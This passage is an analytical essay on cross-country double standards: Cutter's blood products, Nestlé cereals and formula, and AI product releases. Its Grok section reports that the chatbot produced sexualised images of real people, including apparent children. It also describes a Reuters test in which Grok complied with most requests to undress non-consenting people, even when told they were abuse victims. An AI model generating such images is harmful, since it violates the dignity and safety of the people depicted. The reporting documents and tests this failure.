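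Cutter received American approval for a heated version of its concentrate on 29 February 1984. Bogdanich and Koli (2003), in *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's*, used company records from lawsuits to trace what Cutter did with the unheated version. The company kept making it until August, apparently to protect its profit on several fixed-price contracts. Minutes of a November company meeting recorded "excess nonheated inventory" and a plan to look again at whether foreign markets would take more of it.

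Cutter did sell more abroad. It exported over five million units in the first three months of 1985, and a March report listed sales to Argentina and orders from the Far East. When a Hong Kong distributor asked about the safer version, Cutter asked it to "use up stocks" of the old one first. Cutter appears to have exported more than 100,000 vials of unheated concentrate, worth over $4 million, after the safer version went on sale.

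In March 1985 Jack Wood (1985), Cutter's vice president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wrote to a London doctor about 1,000 vials of Koate, Cutter's unheated concentrate. He said Cutter would not sell them in Britain, citing "dramatic changes" there concerning heat-treated products. In the same months, Cutter was still shipping the unheated concentrate to Asia and Latin America.

Bayer told Bogdanich and Koli that Cutter had behaved "responsibly, ethically and humanely". Bayer said that some customers doubted whether the heated product worked, that a shortage of plasma limited production, and that some countries were slow to approve it. The last point had some truth. In a June 1985 bulletin to customers, *Important Product Information Regarding Non-Heat-Treated Antihemophilic Factor (Human)* (1985), Cutter mentioned countries that had not yet registered the heated version and urged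 customers to help obtain approval.

Bayer's explanation is less convincing for Taiwan, where a health official said Cutter had not applied for approval until July 1985. Cutter may also have worsened the plasma shortage by using plasma to make more of the old product. Its staff discussed delaying Japan's approval of the heated version to clear old stock, although Bayer said they did not act on the idea. A former product manager, Gary Mull, denied that anyone had ordered him to sell the concentrate abroad to avoid a financial loss.

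On balance, the documents support a charge of arbitrage. Cutter had a safer product, knew that rich countries were turning against the old one, and looked for countries that would still accept the old one. The saving was unusually large because Cutter had already paid for stock it would otherwise have had to destroy. Governments in rich countries also sometimes put using up stocks ahead of safety. Two French health officials went to prison for continuing to use up unheated concentrate in 1985.

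At a meeting in May 1985, the FDA's head of blood products, Harry Meyer, told the companies that they had broken a voluntary agreement to withdraw the old medicine, and ordered them to comply. According to Cutter's record of the meeting, he also wanted the matter "quietly solved", without alerting Congress or the public. Cutter Biological said in a letter to the FDA that it stopped making and distributing all unheated clotting products on 21 June. The exports had continued for over a year after Cutter launched the heated version, and they ended within weeks of the order.

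More than 100 people with haemophilia in Hong Kong and Taiwan contracted HIV after using Cutter's unheated concentrate. Some probably contracted it before the heated version existed, and no HIV test was available to show when. Bogdanich and Koli therefore could not establish how many infections the later exports caused, although the documents record the shipments in detail.

### Sugar in Nestlé's baby cereals

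In the best-known recent comparison, the Swiss campaign group Public Eye reported in April 2024 that Nestlé added sugar or honey to baby foods in Asia, Africa and Latin America when equivalent products in richer countries had none. Its November 2025 investigation, *Nestlé Africa's baby food sugar scandal*, covered Cerelac, the most popular baby cereal in Africa. Local activists bought the products in 20 African countries, and the French laboratory Inovalys analysed them.

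allAfrica's *Nestlé Accused of 'Risking Health of Babies for Profit' With Sugary Cereals* (2025) covers 94 samples of Nestlé baby cereal, all for babies aged six months and over. More than 90% contained added sugar, at an average of about 6 grams a serving. The amounts ranged from about 5 grams in countries such as Egypt and Nigeria to 7.5 grams in a product from Kenya. Nestlé's main baby cereal brand in Switzerland has no added sugar, and neither do its Cerelac products for the same age group in Germany and Britain.

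The African average was 50% higher than the average in the 2024 investigation and twice the level in India, according to Public Eye's *Sugar scandal*. Those ratios imply about 4 grams in the 2024 investigation and 3 grams in India, so poorer countries also differed considerably from one another. The activists did not sample products in proportion to sales, so the 90% figure does not measure how much of the cereal that African babies eat is sweetened. But other businesses had imported nearly all the unsweetened products they found from Europe. The only ones Nestlé intended for Africa were two new versions in South Africa.

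About two-thirds of the packets did not state how much sugar Nestlé had added, so the comparison required a laboratory and parents in those countries could not have made it themselves.

Nestlé called the report misleading and denied having double standards. It said its recipes were well within national limits and its own limit on added sugar was far below the limit in the Codex Alimentarius, the UN's international food standards. Neither point rebuts the charge, because a double standard can be legal. WHO guidance is stricter than those limits and recommends no added sugar in foods for children under three.

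Nestlé's stronger argument was that babies must like the cereal for it to help prevent malnutrition. Cerelac contains added vitamins and minerals, and a child who refuses it gets none of them. Adding sugar would count as legitimate local adaptation if African babies were much more likely than Swiss babies to reject unsweetened cereal, but Nestlé offered no evidence that they are. On its own website for South African parents, Nestlé warns that children can get used to sweet foods and advises limiting all added sugars. It is also introducing unsweetened versions in Africa, so it presumably expects babies there to eat them.

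Under-investment is an even weaker explanation, because Cerelac's sales in Africa exceed $250 million a year, Nestlé has over half the market, and the company already sells unsweetened cereal in Europe.

It is harder to say whether this is regulatory arbitrage. African rules allow the sugar, but the tests do not show that European rules made Nestlé leave it out. European parents may have come to expect unsweetened cereal. If so, Nestlé was responding to a difference in demand, and Riles's condition that all relevant differences be legal would not hold. Weak labelling rules could still have contributed, since parents are unlikely to demand less sugar when the packet doesn't list the amount.

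The tests did not measure harm to children either. Early exposure to sugar can create a lasting preference for sweet foods, and the WHO considers it a major risk factor for obesity. To estimate how much Cerelac contributes, researchers would have to follow children who ate different versions and account for the rest of their diets.

In India, Cerelac's largest market, the 2024 report caused public anger and a fall in the share price, and Nestlé announced 14 new versions without added sugar. Publicity seems to have achieved this without a new law, as it did with the drug labels of the early 1980s. Nestlé also said it aimed to offer unsweetened versions in every market by the end of 2025. Campaigners want it to remove added sugar from all its baby foods instead. An unsweetened version protects only babies whose parents can find it and know why to choose it.

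## Infant deaths after Nestlé entered new markets

*Mortality from Nestlé's Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many more babies died in poorer countries after Nestlé began selling formula there. Comparing labels and recipes cannot show how many people the weaker versions of a product harmed. The study, last revised in January 2025, is still a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

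### The formula controversy

In the 1960s, formula sales fell in rich countries as birth rates dropped and more mothers returned to breastfeeding. Companies looked for new customers in poorer countries, and Nestlé, which had about 40% of the world market, was usually among the first to arrive. In its 1969 annual report, Nestlé told investors that more births were taking place in maternity hospitals, where mothers were easier to reach and medical staff could influence what babies were fed.

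Critics accused Nestlé of giving hospitals free or cheap formula, often through saleswomen dressed as nurses. Free formula can end breastfeeding because a mother's body makes less milk when her newborn drinks something else. By the time the free supply runs out, her milk may have dried up, in which case she has to buy formula.

Science for the People's *Exporting Infant Malnutrition* explains that infant formula must be mixed with measured amounts of pure water and fed from clean bottles and teats. Contaminated water can give a baby diarrhoea severe enough to cause fatal dehydration. A mother who cannot afford enough powder, or cannot read the instructions, may add too much water and leave the baby malnourished. War on Want, a British charity, found a Nigerian mother who was feeding her baby mostly water.

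Doctors had warned of such deaths for decades. WABA's *The Build Up to the Nestlé Boycott*, a campaigners' history, recounts that the doctor Cicely Williams gave a speech called "Milk and Murder" to the Singapore Rotary Club in 1939. The club's president, who chaired the meeting, was also the local president of Nestlé. The issue became widely known only after a 1973 interview with two child-health doctors in *New Internationalist* and a 1974 War on Want pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*.

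A Swiss group translated the pamphlet as "Nestlé Kills Babies", and Nestlé sued for libel. According to Baby Milk Action's *Publications cited and further background information*, the company dropped its complaint about several statements, including the claim that its selling practices had killed or permanently injured thousands of infants. It won its case over the title because the judge took "kills" to mean deliberate killing. But the judge found that Nestlé used nurses for advertising, and said the company needed "fundamentally to rethink its advertising practices".

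American activists called a boycott of Nestlé in July 1977, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing in May 1978. Oswaldo Ballarin, the president of Nestlé Brazil, was asked whether he agreed that people should not use formula where the water was impure. "Of course not! But we cannot cope with that," he replied, according to a transcript of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Infant Formula Abuse*. Frank Sprole of Bristol-Myers, another manufacturer, said the main causes of infant death were poverty, unsafe water and poor health care. Derrick Jelliffe, a specialist in infant nutrition, blamed formula for 10 million deaths a year. Stephen Joseph of the US aid agency put the figure at up to 1 million.

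In 1981, the World Health Assembly adopted the Code, which restricts the promotion of formula. Only the United States voted against it. WABA reports that Nestlé agreed in January 1984 to follow the Code everywhere except Western Europe, and that campaigners ended the boycott that October. They relaunched it in October 1988, after accusing Nestlé of still giving hospitals free formula.

### How the study compared siblings

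Anttila-Hughes and colleagues compared children born to the same mother before and after Nestlé entered the market. Comparing the babies of mothers who use formula with those of other mothers could be misleading, because the two groups may differ in income, health or work.

The dates of Nestlé's entry came from its annual reports, which list the kinds of product the company imported or made in each country. A country's entry year was the first in which Nestlé reported sales or production in the category that included infant formula. The birth data came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which women aged 15 to 49 list all their children and the age at which any of them died. The final sample contained 2.6 million births in 38 countries. Nestlé entered 18 of these countries between 1969 and 2012, and the other 20 served as a comparison.

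The calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that in a country Nestlé entered, 80 of every 1,000 older siblings died before their first birthday, as did 85 of every 1,000 younger siblings born after entry. Over the same years, the rate in the comparison countries fell from 80 to 70. Without Nestlé's entry, the rate would have been expected to fall by 10, but it rose by 5, so the estimated effect of entry is 15 additional deaths per 1,000 births. The real calculation also adjusts for the child's sex, birth order and year of birth, and covers the first five years after entry.

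Comparing siblings removes the influence of anything about a family that stays the same between births. The typical gap between births was 29 months, so most families' circumstances had little time to change.

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues made separate estimates for households with clean and unclean water. Clean sources included pipes, protected wells and rainwater, and unclean sources included rivers, unprotected wells and water delivered by tanker. Deaths should have risen in both groups if formula killed babies mainly by depriving them of the protection in breast milk, but only in households with unclean water if it killed them mainly because it was mixed with contaminated water.

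### The estimated deaths

In households with unclean water, Nestlé's entry was followed by 19.4 additional infant deaths per 1,000 births (95% confidence interval about 10 to 28), a 27% increase over the average rate of 73. The increase grew from 6 per 1,000 in the year of entry to 33 by the fifth year afterward, consistent with Nestlé gradually reaching more customers.

In households with clean water, the estimated increase was 3.6 per 1,000, not statistically different from zero. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues conclude that contaminated water caused the deaths, not the loss of breastfeeding. They are probably right about the main cause, but it is too strong to say that there was no effect in households with clean water. The data for these households are compatible with an increase of up to 8 per 1,000, and in three of the five years after entry the increase was about 10 per 1,000 and statistically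 significant. Formula may also have made babies ill without killing them, which the study did not measure.

To estimate the deaths in 1981, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues multiplied the 53.8 million births that year in the poorer countries where Nestlé sold formula by the share of households with unclean water and by the 19.4 deaths per 1,000 births. The result was about 212,000 deaths. Dividing 212,000 by 0.0194 gives about 10.9 million births, a fifth of the 53.8 million, which is consistent with about one household in five having unclean water.

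But the calculation assumes that the effect measured in the first five years after entry also applied in countries where Nestlé had sold formula for much longer. It also relies mostly on later evidence, since 12 of the 18 entry dates fall after 1981. The published range of 114,000 to 310,000 deaths reflects only statistical error, not the uncertainty from these assumptions.

The study's total of 10.9 million deaths between 1960 and 2015 is weaker still. (It matches the number of births above only by coincidence.) Anttila-Hughes and colleagues calculated it by assuming that deaths rose steadily from zero in 1960 to their estimate for 1981, then changed steadily between their estimates for 1981, 2000 and 2015. The increase of 19.4 per 1,000 is much better supported than either total.

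### Did Nestlé's entry cause the deaths?

If Nestlé had chosen countries where infant health was about to worsen, the study's estimate would include deaths that formula didn't cause. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues read 60 years of Nestlé's annual reports and found that the company cited population, birth rates and disposable income as reasons for its expansion, and never mentioned health. In data from 171 countries, they found that Nestlé was more likely to enter larger and richer countries, while the infant death rate made no difference.

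There was no sign that infant deaths were already rising faster in the 18 countries during the three years before Nestlé arrived. However, the yearly estimates are so imprecise that this check could easily have missed a difference of 10 per 1,000, half the size of the effect.

Something else that affects infant deaths could have changed when Nestlé entered a market. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues answer that any such change would have had to raise deaths only in households with unclean water. That rules out many possibilities, but a cholera outbreak or the closure of rural clinics would also hurt these households most. Such events seem unlikely to have coincided with Nestlé's arrival in several countries, though. Other formula companies are a more likely complication, because they often entered at about the same time. The estimate may therefore measure the effect of formula in general, including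 other companies' brands.

Some of the entry dates are also doubtful. Seven of the 18 are from 1993 onward, when Nestlé's reports combined formula with other milk products and, later, ice cream. The 1997 date for Vietnam might mark the arrival of ordinary powdered milk. Mistakes like this would usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the finding.

The most hostile critic is Chuck Dinerstein, a doctor at the American Council on Science and Health. In *A 40-Year Controversy*, Dinerstein (2018) called the first version of the study "advocacy disguised as science". He objected that it had no data on which mothers used formula or whether they treated the water first, and that the rise in formula use when Nestlé arrived was only an assumption.

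The objection does not undermine the main estimate, which averages over all households with unclean water, including those that never bought formula. If few mothers had used formula, or most had boiled the water, the estimate should have been close to zero. But Dinerstein is right that the study never observed a baby drinking contaminated formula, so the mechanism is an inference. Mothers with unclean water also tend to be poorer, and may have diluted the powder to save money. The first version of the study has some evidence against this alternative explanation, because the result for water barely changed when Anttila-Hughes and colleagues also allowed the effect to differ by household wealth and the mother's education.

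Missing data on formula use also makes it harder to judge whether the estimate of 19.4 additional deaths per 1,000 births is plausible. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues checked it by assuming that 63% of babies received formula, that Nestlé sold 22% to 40% of that formula, and that formula-fed babies were 10.5 times as likely to die of diarrhoea as babies given only breast milk. From these assumptions, they calculated that Nestlé's entry would cause 15 to 28 additional deaths per 1,000 births, a range that includes their estimate.

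These assumptions imply that Nestlé's formula reached 14% to 25% of babies. But in the study's comparison of 103 countries, the share of young babies receiving formula or other milks was only about 7 to 10 percentage points higher where Nestlé was present. Under the same assumptions about diarrhoea, it would kill about 14 of every 1,000 babies in households with unclean water. If formula multiplied that risk by 10.5, it would add about 130 deaths per 1,000 babies who switched. Deaths should then rise by about 9 to 13 per 1,000 births if 7% to 10% of babies switched. This check is crude, partly because the feeding data describe whole countries at one point in time, but it suggests that the true effect was large and may be nearer the bottom of the study's range than to 19.4 deaths per 1,000 births.

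Nestlé has consistently denied marketing formula unethically. After a later report on the industry's marketing, it said it acts responsibly and would stop promoting formula for babies under six months in all countries by the end of 2022, according to *Health workers given incentives to push baby formula*. Nestlé did not address in either statement whether its earlier sales caused infant deaths.

### Why the estimate doubled

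The first version of the study, from March 2018, put the effect at 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births. The figure of 19.4 appeared in a July 2023 revision and remains in the 2025 version.

| | March 2018 | July 2023 and January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2.48 million births, 46 countries | 2.62 million births, 38 countries |
| Unclean water | Surface water only, such as rivers | Also unprotected wells and springs, tankers and carts |
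| Main comparison | Babies born in the same region | Babies born to the same mother |
| Weight of each country | Varied with the survey data | Equal |
| Additional deaths per 1,000 births with unclean water | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| Estimated deaths in 1981 | 66,000 | 212,000 |

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues made all these changes at once and did not report how much each contributed. Two of the changes probably didn't cause the increase. The wider definition of unclean water added sources that are generally safer than rivers, which should have lowered the average effect if anything, although it raised the estimated number of deaths in 1981 by covering more households. Comparing siblings is also an unlikely explanation, because the first version included a sibling comparison as a check, and its figures imply only about 5.4 additional deaths per 1,000.

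A new statistical method, which Anttila-Hughes and colleagues adopted in 2023, is a more likely explanation for the increase in the estimate. The older method could compare countries Nestlé entered later with countries it had already entered. If deaths in the earlier countries were still rising because of formula, the effect in the later ones would look too small. The new method avoids this problem. The estimated effect did grow for several years after entry, so part of the increase in the estimate may correct an earlier underestimate.

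The choice of countries could also affect the result. Missing data removed Ecuador and Eswatini from the group of countries that Nestlé entered, Angola and Turkey joined it, and most of the comparison countries changed. Equal weighting gave Cambodia, with 1,619 births in the sample, as much influence as Egypt, with 91,543. Because the estimate doubled after such choices, it is less certain than its confidence interval implies. However, both versions found a substantial increase in deaths where the water was unclean and no clear increase elsewhere, so this pattern is more reliable than the estimated size of the increase.

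### Unsafe water and lax law

The danger came from using formula with unclean water. Gertler, one of the study's economists, described formula as "a vector for bad water". Sprole, defending the industry, blamed the water instead of the formula. But families with unclean water had been using it before Nestlé arrived, and the sibling comparison estimates how many deaths formula added.

The same tin of formula could be fairly safe in Zurich and deadly in a village that drew its water from a river. Comparing the ingredients and labels in the two places might have revealed no double standard. A company can give every customer an identical product and still expose some of them to far more danger if the product is only safe under conditions they lack.

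The study also provides little evidence about regulatory arbitrage, because it measured when Nestlé entered a country and not how strict that country's laws were. Nestlé said it entered markets for commercial reasons, and the statistics on population and income support this. Weak advertising rules may have made some markets more attractive, but the mortality data don't show this, nor can they show how many babies a stricter law would have saved.

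A separate estimate for countries that Nestlé entered after it accepted the Code in 1984 is the closest thing to a test of regulation. After Nestlé entered these countries, there were 12.4 additional deaths per 1,000 births in households with unclean water. This shows that formula remained dangerous in these households after the company had promised to change its marketing. The increase was smaller than the overall figure, but the countries and decades were different, so the Code may not be the reason. The estimate does not show that the Code was useless either, since critics dispute whether Nestlé followed it.

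Rules on the product itself might have helped more. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues suggest that companies could sell formula already mixed with clean water, or pack chlorine tablets with the powder. Either would raise the cost. If a company had rejected such a measure because no law required it, that would resemble regulatory arbitrage.

Nestlé's managing director, Arthur Fürer, rejected restricting formula to pharmacies and doctors. In Time's *The Formula Flap*, he pointed out that nobody demands this for wine, although many people get drunk and some cause fatal accidents. But a wine drinker can avoid most of the danger by drinking less, while a mother without clean water has to purify water for every bottle. If free formula in the hospital has dried up her milk, she can't easily go back to breastfeeding.

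## How AI products have been released in different countries

The evidence on AI releases comes mainly from company announcements, court rulings and journalists' tests. Nobody appears to have sampled AI products across countries as the Office of Technology Assessment sampled drug labels, so most known cases either caused a scandal or were announced by the company.

### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its users a tool for editing photos with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many used it to digitally undress women and children. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

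On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying users (Fortune, 2026). Five days later it announced that the Grok account would no longer, for any user, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also announced that it would block the generation of such pictures, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

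The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* reported that the announcement left it unclear what X had stopped and what it had only geoblocked. Kurtenbach (2026), in the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, interpreted the geographic limit as covering editing as well.

The geoblock appears to be regulatory arbitrage. X had built the block and could have applied it to everyone by leaving out the location check. The only reason it gave for the difference was the law, so the case meets Riles's condition. Grok did not check whether the person in a picture had consented, so X left the tool open to abuse in countries where victims had the least legal help. X could reply that adults may want swimsuit pictures of themselves and that a country which allows this has made a legitimate choice, but without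 a consent check the tool was not limited to such pictures.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had said earlier that week that platforms could protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to The Record. A national regulator has good reason to say this when Musk is accusing its government of censorship, but Ofcom was also telling the company that it did not have to help anyone abroad.

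Tests soon showed that Grok did not work as X had announced. The day after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still use the editing tool on X and on Grok's own website and app. Someone with a free account in California could still generate pictures of people in bikinis.

Reuters ran a test of Grok, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented, and sometimes added that those people were victims of abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every similar request.

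Reuters did not report results separately for the two countries, but Grok produced such images for at least one reporter in London. People who make them in Britain can face prosecution. X's geoblock covered only Grok inside X, so it may not have applied to the separate chatbot that Reuters tested. Whether or not it applied, Britain's strict law would not have protected a real victim.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis, which found that an overwhelming majority of the content it examined from Grok users showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that X broke its promise, because X had promised to restrict only pictures of real people.

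The announced policy therefore fits arbitrage, but Grok's behaviour in the tests looks more like neglect of safety in every market. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X's three assessments so far never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X may therefore have had few safeguards in Europe that it could leave out in other countries.

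### Blocks, court orders and a new ban

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both have weaker consumer agencies than Britain or the EU, but Fortune notes that both have strict rules against online pornography. Indonesia has used a 2008 law to charge local and foreign creators on the subscription site OnlyFans, according to the same report.

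The blocks quickly led to promises. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, citing additional safeguards that it did not describe. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X made a written commitment to prevent abuse, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* reports that X promised stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, better enforcement of its own policies and a procedure for incidents. These promises are vague, and they don't establish that Grok now refuses requests for sexualised images in Indonesia. Still, a block cuts off all of a company's revenue in a country at once, which makes it a powerful threat from a country as populous as Indonesia, though one from a small country might barely affect X.

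European regulators could impose much larger fines but moved more slowly. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened its investigation on 12 January. In October, its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had reached no provisional finding. Ofcom had found by then that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. British law also has a gap that matches the Reuters results. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that, according to Ofcom, the law limits its powers over chatbots that are separate from a social network. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December, when Vergnolle described it as a test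 of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

A Dutch court acted faster. Offlimits, a centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI because it thought the regulators were taking too long. xAI told the court that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. But on 9 March, the day the companies sent Offlimits a categorical denial, Offlimits made a sexualised video of a real person from a single photo. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It rejected xAI's argument that only the users who typed the requests were responsible.

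The Dutch order applies according to where the person in the photo lives, whereas ordinary geoblocking depends on the user's location. Blocking Dutch internet addresses would not stop a user in Lagos from uploading a picture of a woman in Utrecht. Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live, so Offlimits argues that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. If so, a rule that protects one country's residents could also protect people in countries without one.

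That is the winning side's reading, however. The court did not order xAI to protect a woman in Lagos, and it ruled in summary proceedings, which provide quick, provisional decisions. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, adds that the penalty of €100,000 a day is capped at €10 million. A company would reach the cap after 100 days and could treat the €10 million as a cost of doing business.

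In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such images. Leaving old images online is a different failure from generating new ones, but it suggests that X had not cleaned up thoroughly after its promises in January.

An EU ban on "nudification" systems took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers systems built for nudification and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. The ban applies to systems placed on the EU market, so a company could probably comply by changing only its European version. Enforcement may also vary within the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools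 takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the trial of ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and said it planned to open the feature to all users within weeks. The general launch came in July and covered only adults in the United States, according to Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users*. In November, OpenAI extended the feature to Mac, Android and other platforms, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

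The European exclusion could reflect caution about the GDPR's tight conditions on health data. Arbitrage could explain it equally well, because the United States is the lenient country in this case. American health-privacy law does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) notes, so many of the limits come from OpenAI's own promises. These include adding extra encryption, storing health conversations separately and, by default, not using them to train its models.

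The July launch is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI used countries with weak protection as a testing ground. That aim would have given OpenAI good reason to include India or Nigeria, but the launch left both out, even though people there could join the January waiting list. A simpler explanation for starting with the United States is that it is OpenAI's home market and the only country where the feature could connect to medical records, through an American company called b.well. But the United States is also lenient about health data, so the launch there can't show whether the home market or the lenient rules mattered more.

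People who were left out could still ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their health. By July more than 300 million people a week were asking it health questions, and many of them must have lived outside the United States. The ordinary chatbot lacked the separate storage and extra encryption that OpenAI had described as additional protections. Europeans who used it still had their rights under the GDPR, but people in countries without a data law had neither legal rights of that kind nor OpenAI's extra protections.

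Other improvements reached more people, which is consistent with Siegmann and Anderljung's cost argument because these improvements were trained into the models. OpenAI worked with doctors to train two newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, to handle health conversations better, and people can benefit without connecting any records.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 to users generally, not only in countries that required them. Parents could link their account to their child's, set hours when the child could not use the chatbot and switch off functions such as image generation. OpenAI released age prediction in January 2026, and some weeks later in the EU.

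ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter filters on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, launched on 19 August 2026. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026), a news analysis in Singapore's Straits Times, does not list the countries where the product is available but treats it as relevant to teenagers in Singapore. Singapore had required app stores to check ages since April and planned to extend this to social media, but did not yet require age checks for chatbots.

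The EU waited longest for age prediction. If OpenAI were withholding these protections where the law was lax, the countries with the strictest rules should have received them first. The EU's delay is therefore fairly good evidence against arbitrage for these features, although the missing country list leaves some doubt about the newest one.

American lawsuits probably influenced chatbot safeguards for minors more than any foreign regulator did. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI about a month before it released parental controls. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, faced a similar lawsuit in Florida over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, and in 2025 it banned open-ended chats for users under 18. Once a company has built a safeguard because of lawsuits at home, switching it off abroad saves little and risks another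 scandal.

Teenagers may not get the teen version of ChatGPT even in countries where it is available. Koh notes that people can use ChatGPT without an account, and that nobody checks the age they enter when they register. OpenAI's system for spotting teenagers can only classify people who have signed in. A country that required proof of age could therefore protect its teenagers better than one that didn't, even though both have the same teen version.

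For teenagers, the differences between companies may matter more than those between countries. Koh considers Anthropic the strictest because it requires every user to register, looks for signs that a user is under 18 and closes the accounts it finds. Google has safeguards for registered teenagers, but anyone can use its Gemini chatbot without an account. Koh expects users to move to whichever chatbot restricts them least. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, proposes making the youth filters the default for everyone. That would protect teenagers whom age checks miss, but it would also restrict many adults.

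### Refusing to let Meta train on your posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its AI models on adults' public posts and photos. Whether people could refuse depended heavily on where they lived.

| Place | What users could do | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Object through a form; training began in May 2025, nearly a year late | The GDPR and a request from the Irish regulator |
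| United Kingdom | Object through a simplified form from September 2024 | Talks with the British regulator |
| Brazil | Object through a simplified form after a two-month ban in 2024 | An order from the data protection authority |
| Australia and the United States | Make posts private or delete them | No general legal right to object |

Australia is probably the clearest example of arbitrage among these cases. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's privacy director, told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that the company did not offer Australians the European opt-out, which she attributed to European law. Australia is rich and English-speaking, so under-investment is a poor explanation for the difference. Meta had already built the opt-out form, and offering it to Australians would have added almost no expense, but the company would have lost the data of those who used it.

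Brazil is close to an ideal test, which would compare one country before and after a change. Its privacy law had been in force since 2020 and gave people a right to object to the use of their data. In July 2024, the data protection authority found that Meta had made it excessively difficult for Brazilians to use that right. It ordered the company to stop training AI on their data or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. By the end of August, Meta had agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude the data of anyone under 18. The law stayed the same throughout, so the change came from enforcement, as it seemed to for website tracking.

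The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. Meta did not ask Europeans for consent in advance, which privacy campaigners argued the GDPR required. Europeans instead had to fill in a form to object, which most people never do. If only a few per cent of them objected, Meta took nearly as large a share of public posts in Germany as in Australia.

Meta later made a similar distinction between countries in advertising. From December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they saw, in most of the world but not in the EU, Britain or South Korea, which all have strong privacy regulators. This protection would reduce Meta's revenue, so the economic argument implies that Meta would engage in arbitrage. Meta also gave users elsewhere no way to opt out. It may have left out the three places only because it was waiting for legal clearance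 there, but that would not explain the lack of an opt-out elsewhere.

### Free subscriptions in India

In July 2025 Airtel, an Indian phone company, began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. That October, Google and the phone company Jio announced 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan, starting with customers aged 18 to 25. From 4 November OpenAI gave a year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month (about $4.50), to anyone in India who signed up during the promotion. OpenAI asked for a payment method at sign-up, so people who forgot to cancel could be charged when the year ended.

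Nestlé's free formula also led to paid use, and Google's choice of young adults resembles Nestlé's choice of maternity wards. The parallel is weaker because a mother whose milk has dried up has no easy alternative to formula, while someone whose AI subscription lapses can use the free version of ChatGPT or a competitor. It would be much closer if long use of AI left people less able to study or work without it.

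Competition for new users can explain these offers, even if lax law played no part. India has hundreds of millions of internet users, few of whom pay for software, and three companies were competing to reach them first. Google also offered students a free year in the United States, Japan and South Korea, where regulators are not weak.

The law may have made the offers more attractive to the companies, though. The Indian government published the detailed rules for its 2023 data protection law only in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to comply with most of them. A company that trains its models on conversations gains more from a free user if that user has few rights to refuse. This would be a reason to expand quickly in India, but there is no sign that the companies gave Indian subscribers a less safe product.

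### Iris scans for cryptocurrency

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that aims to let people prove online that they are human, not an AI. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a code. World has given cryptocurrency to people who agree to the scan.

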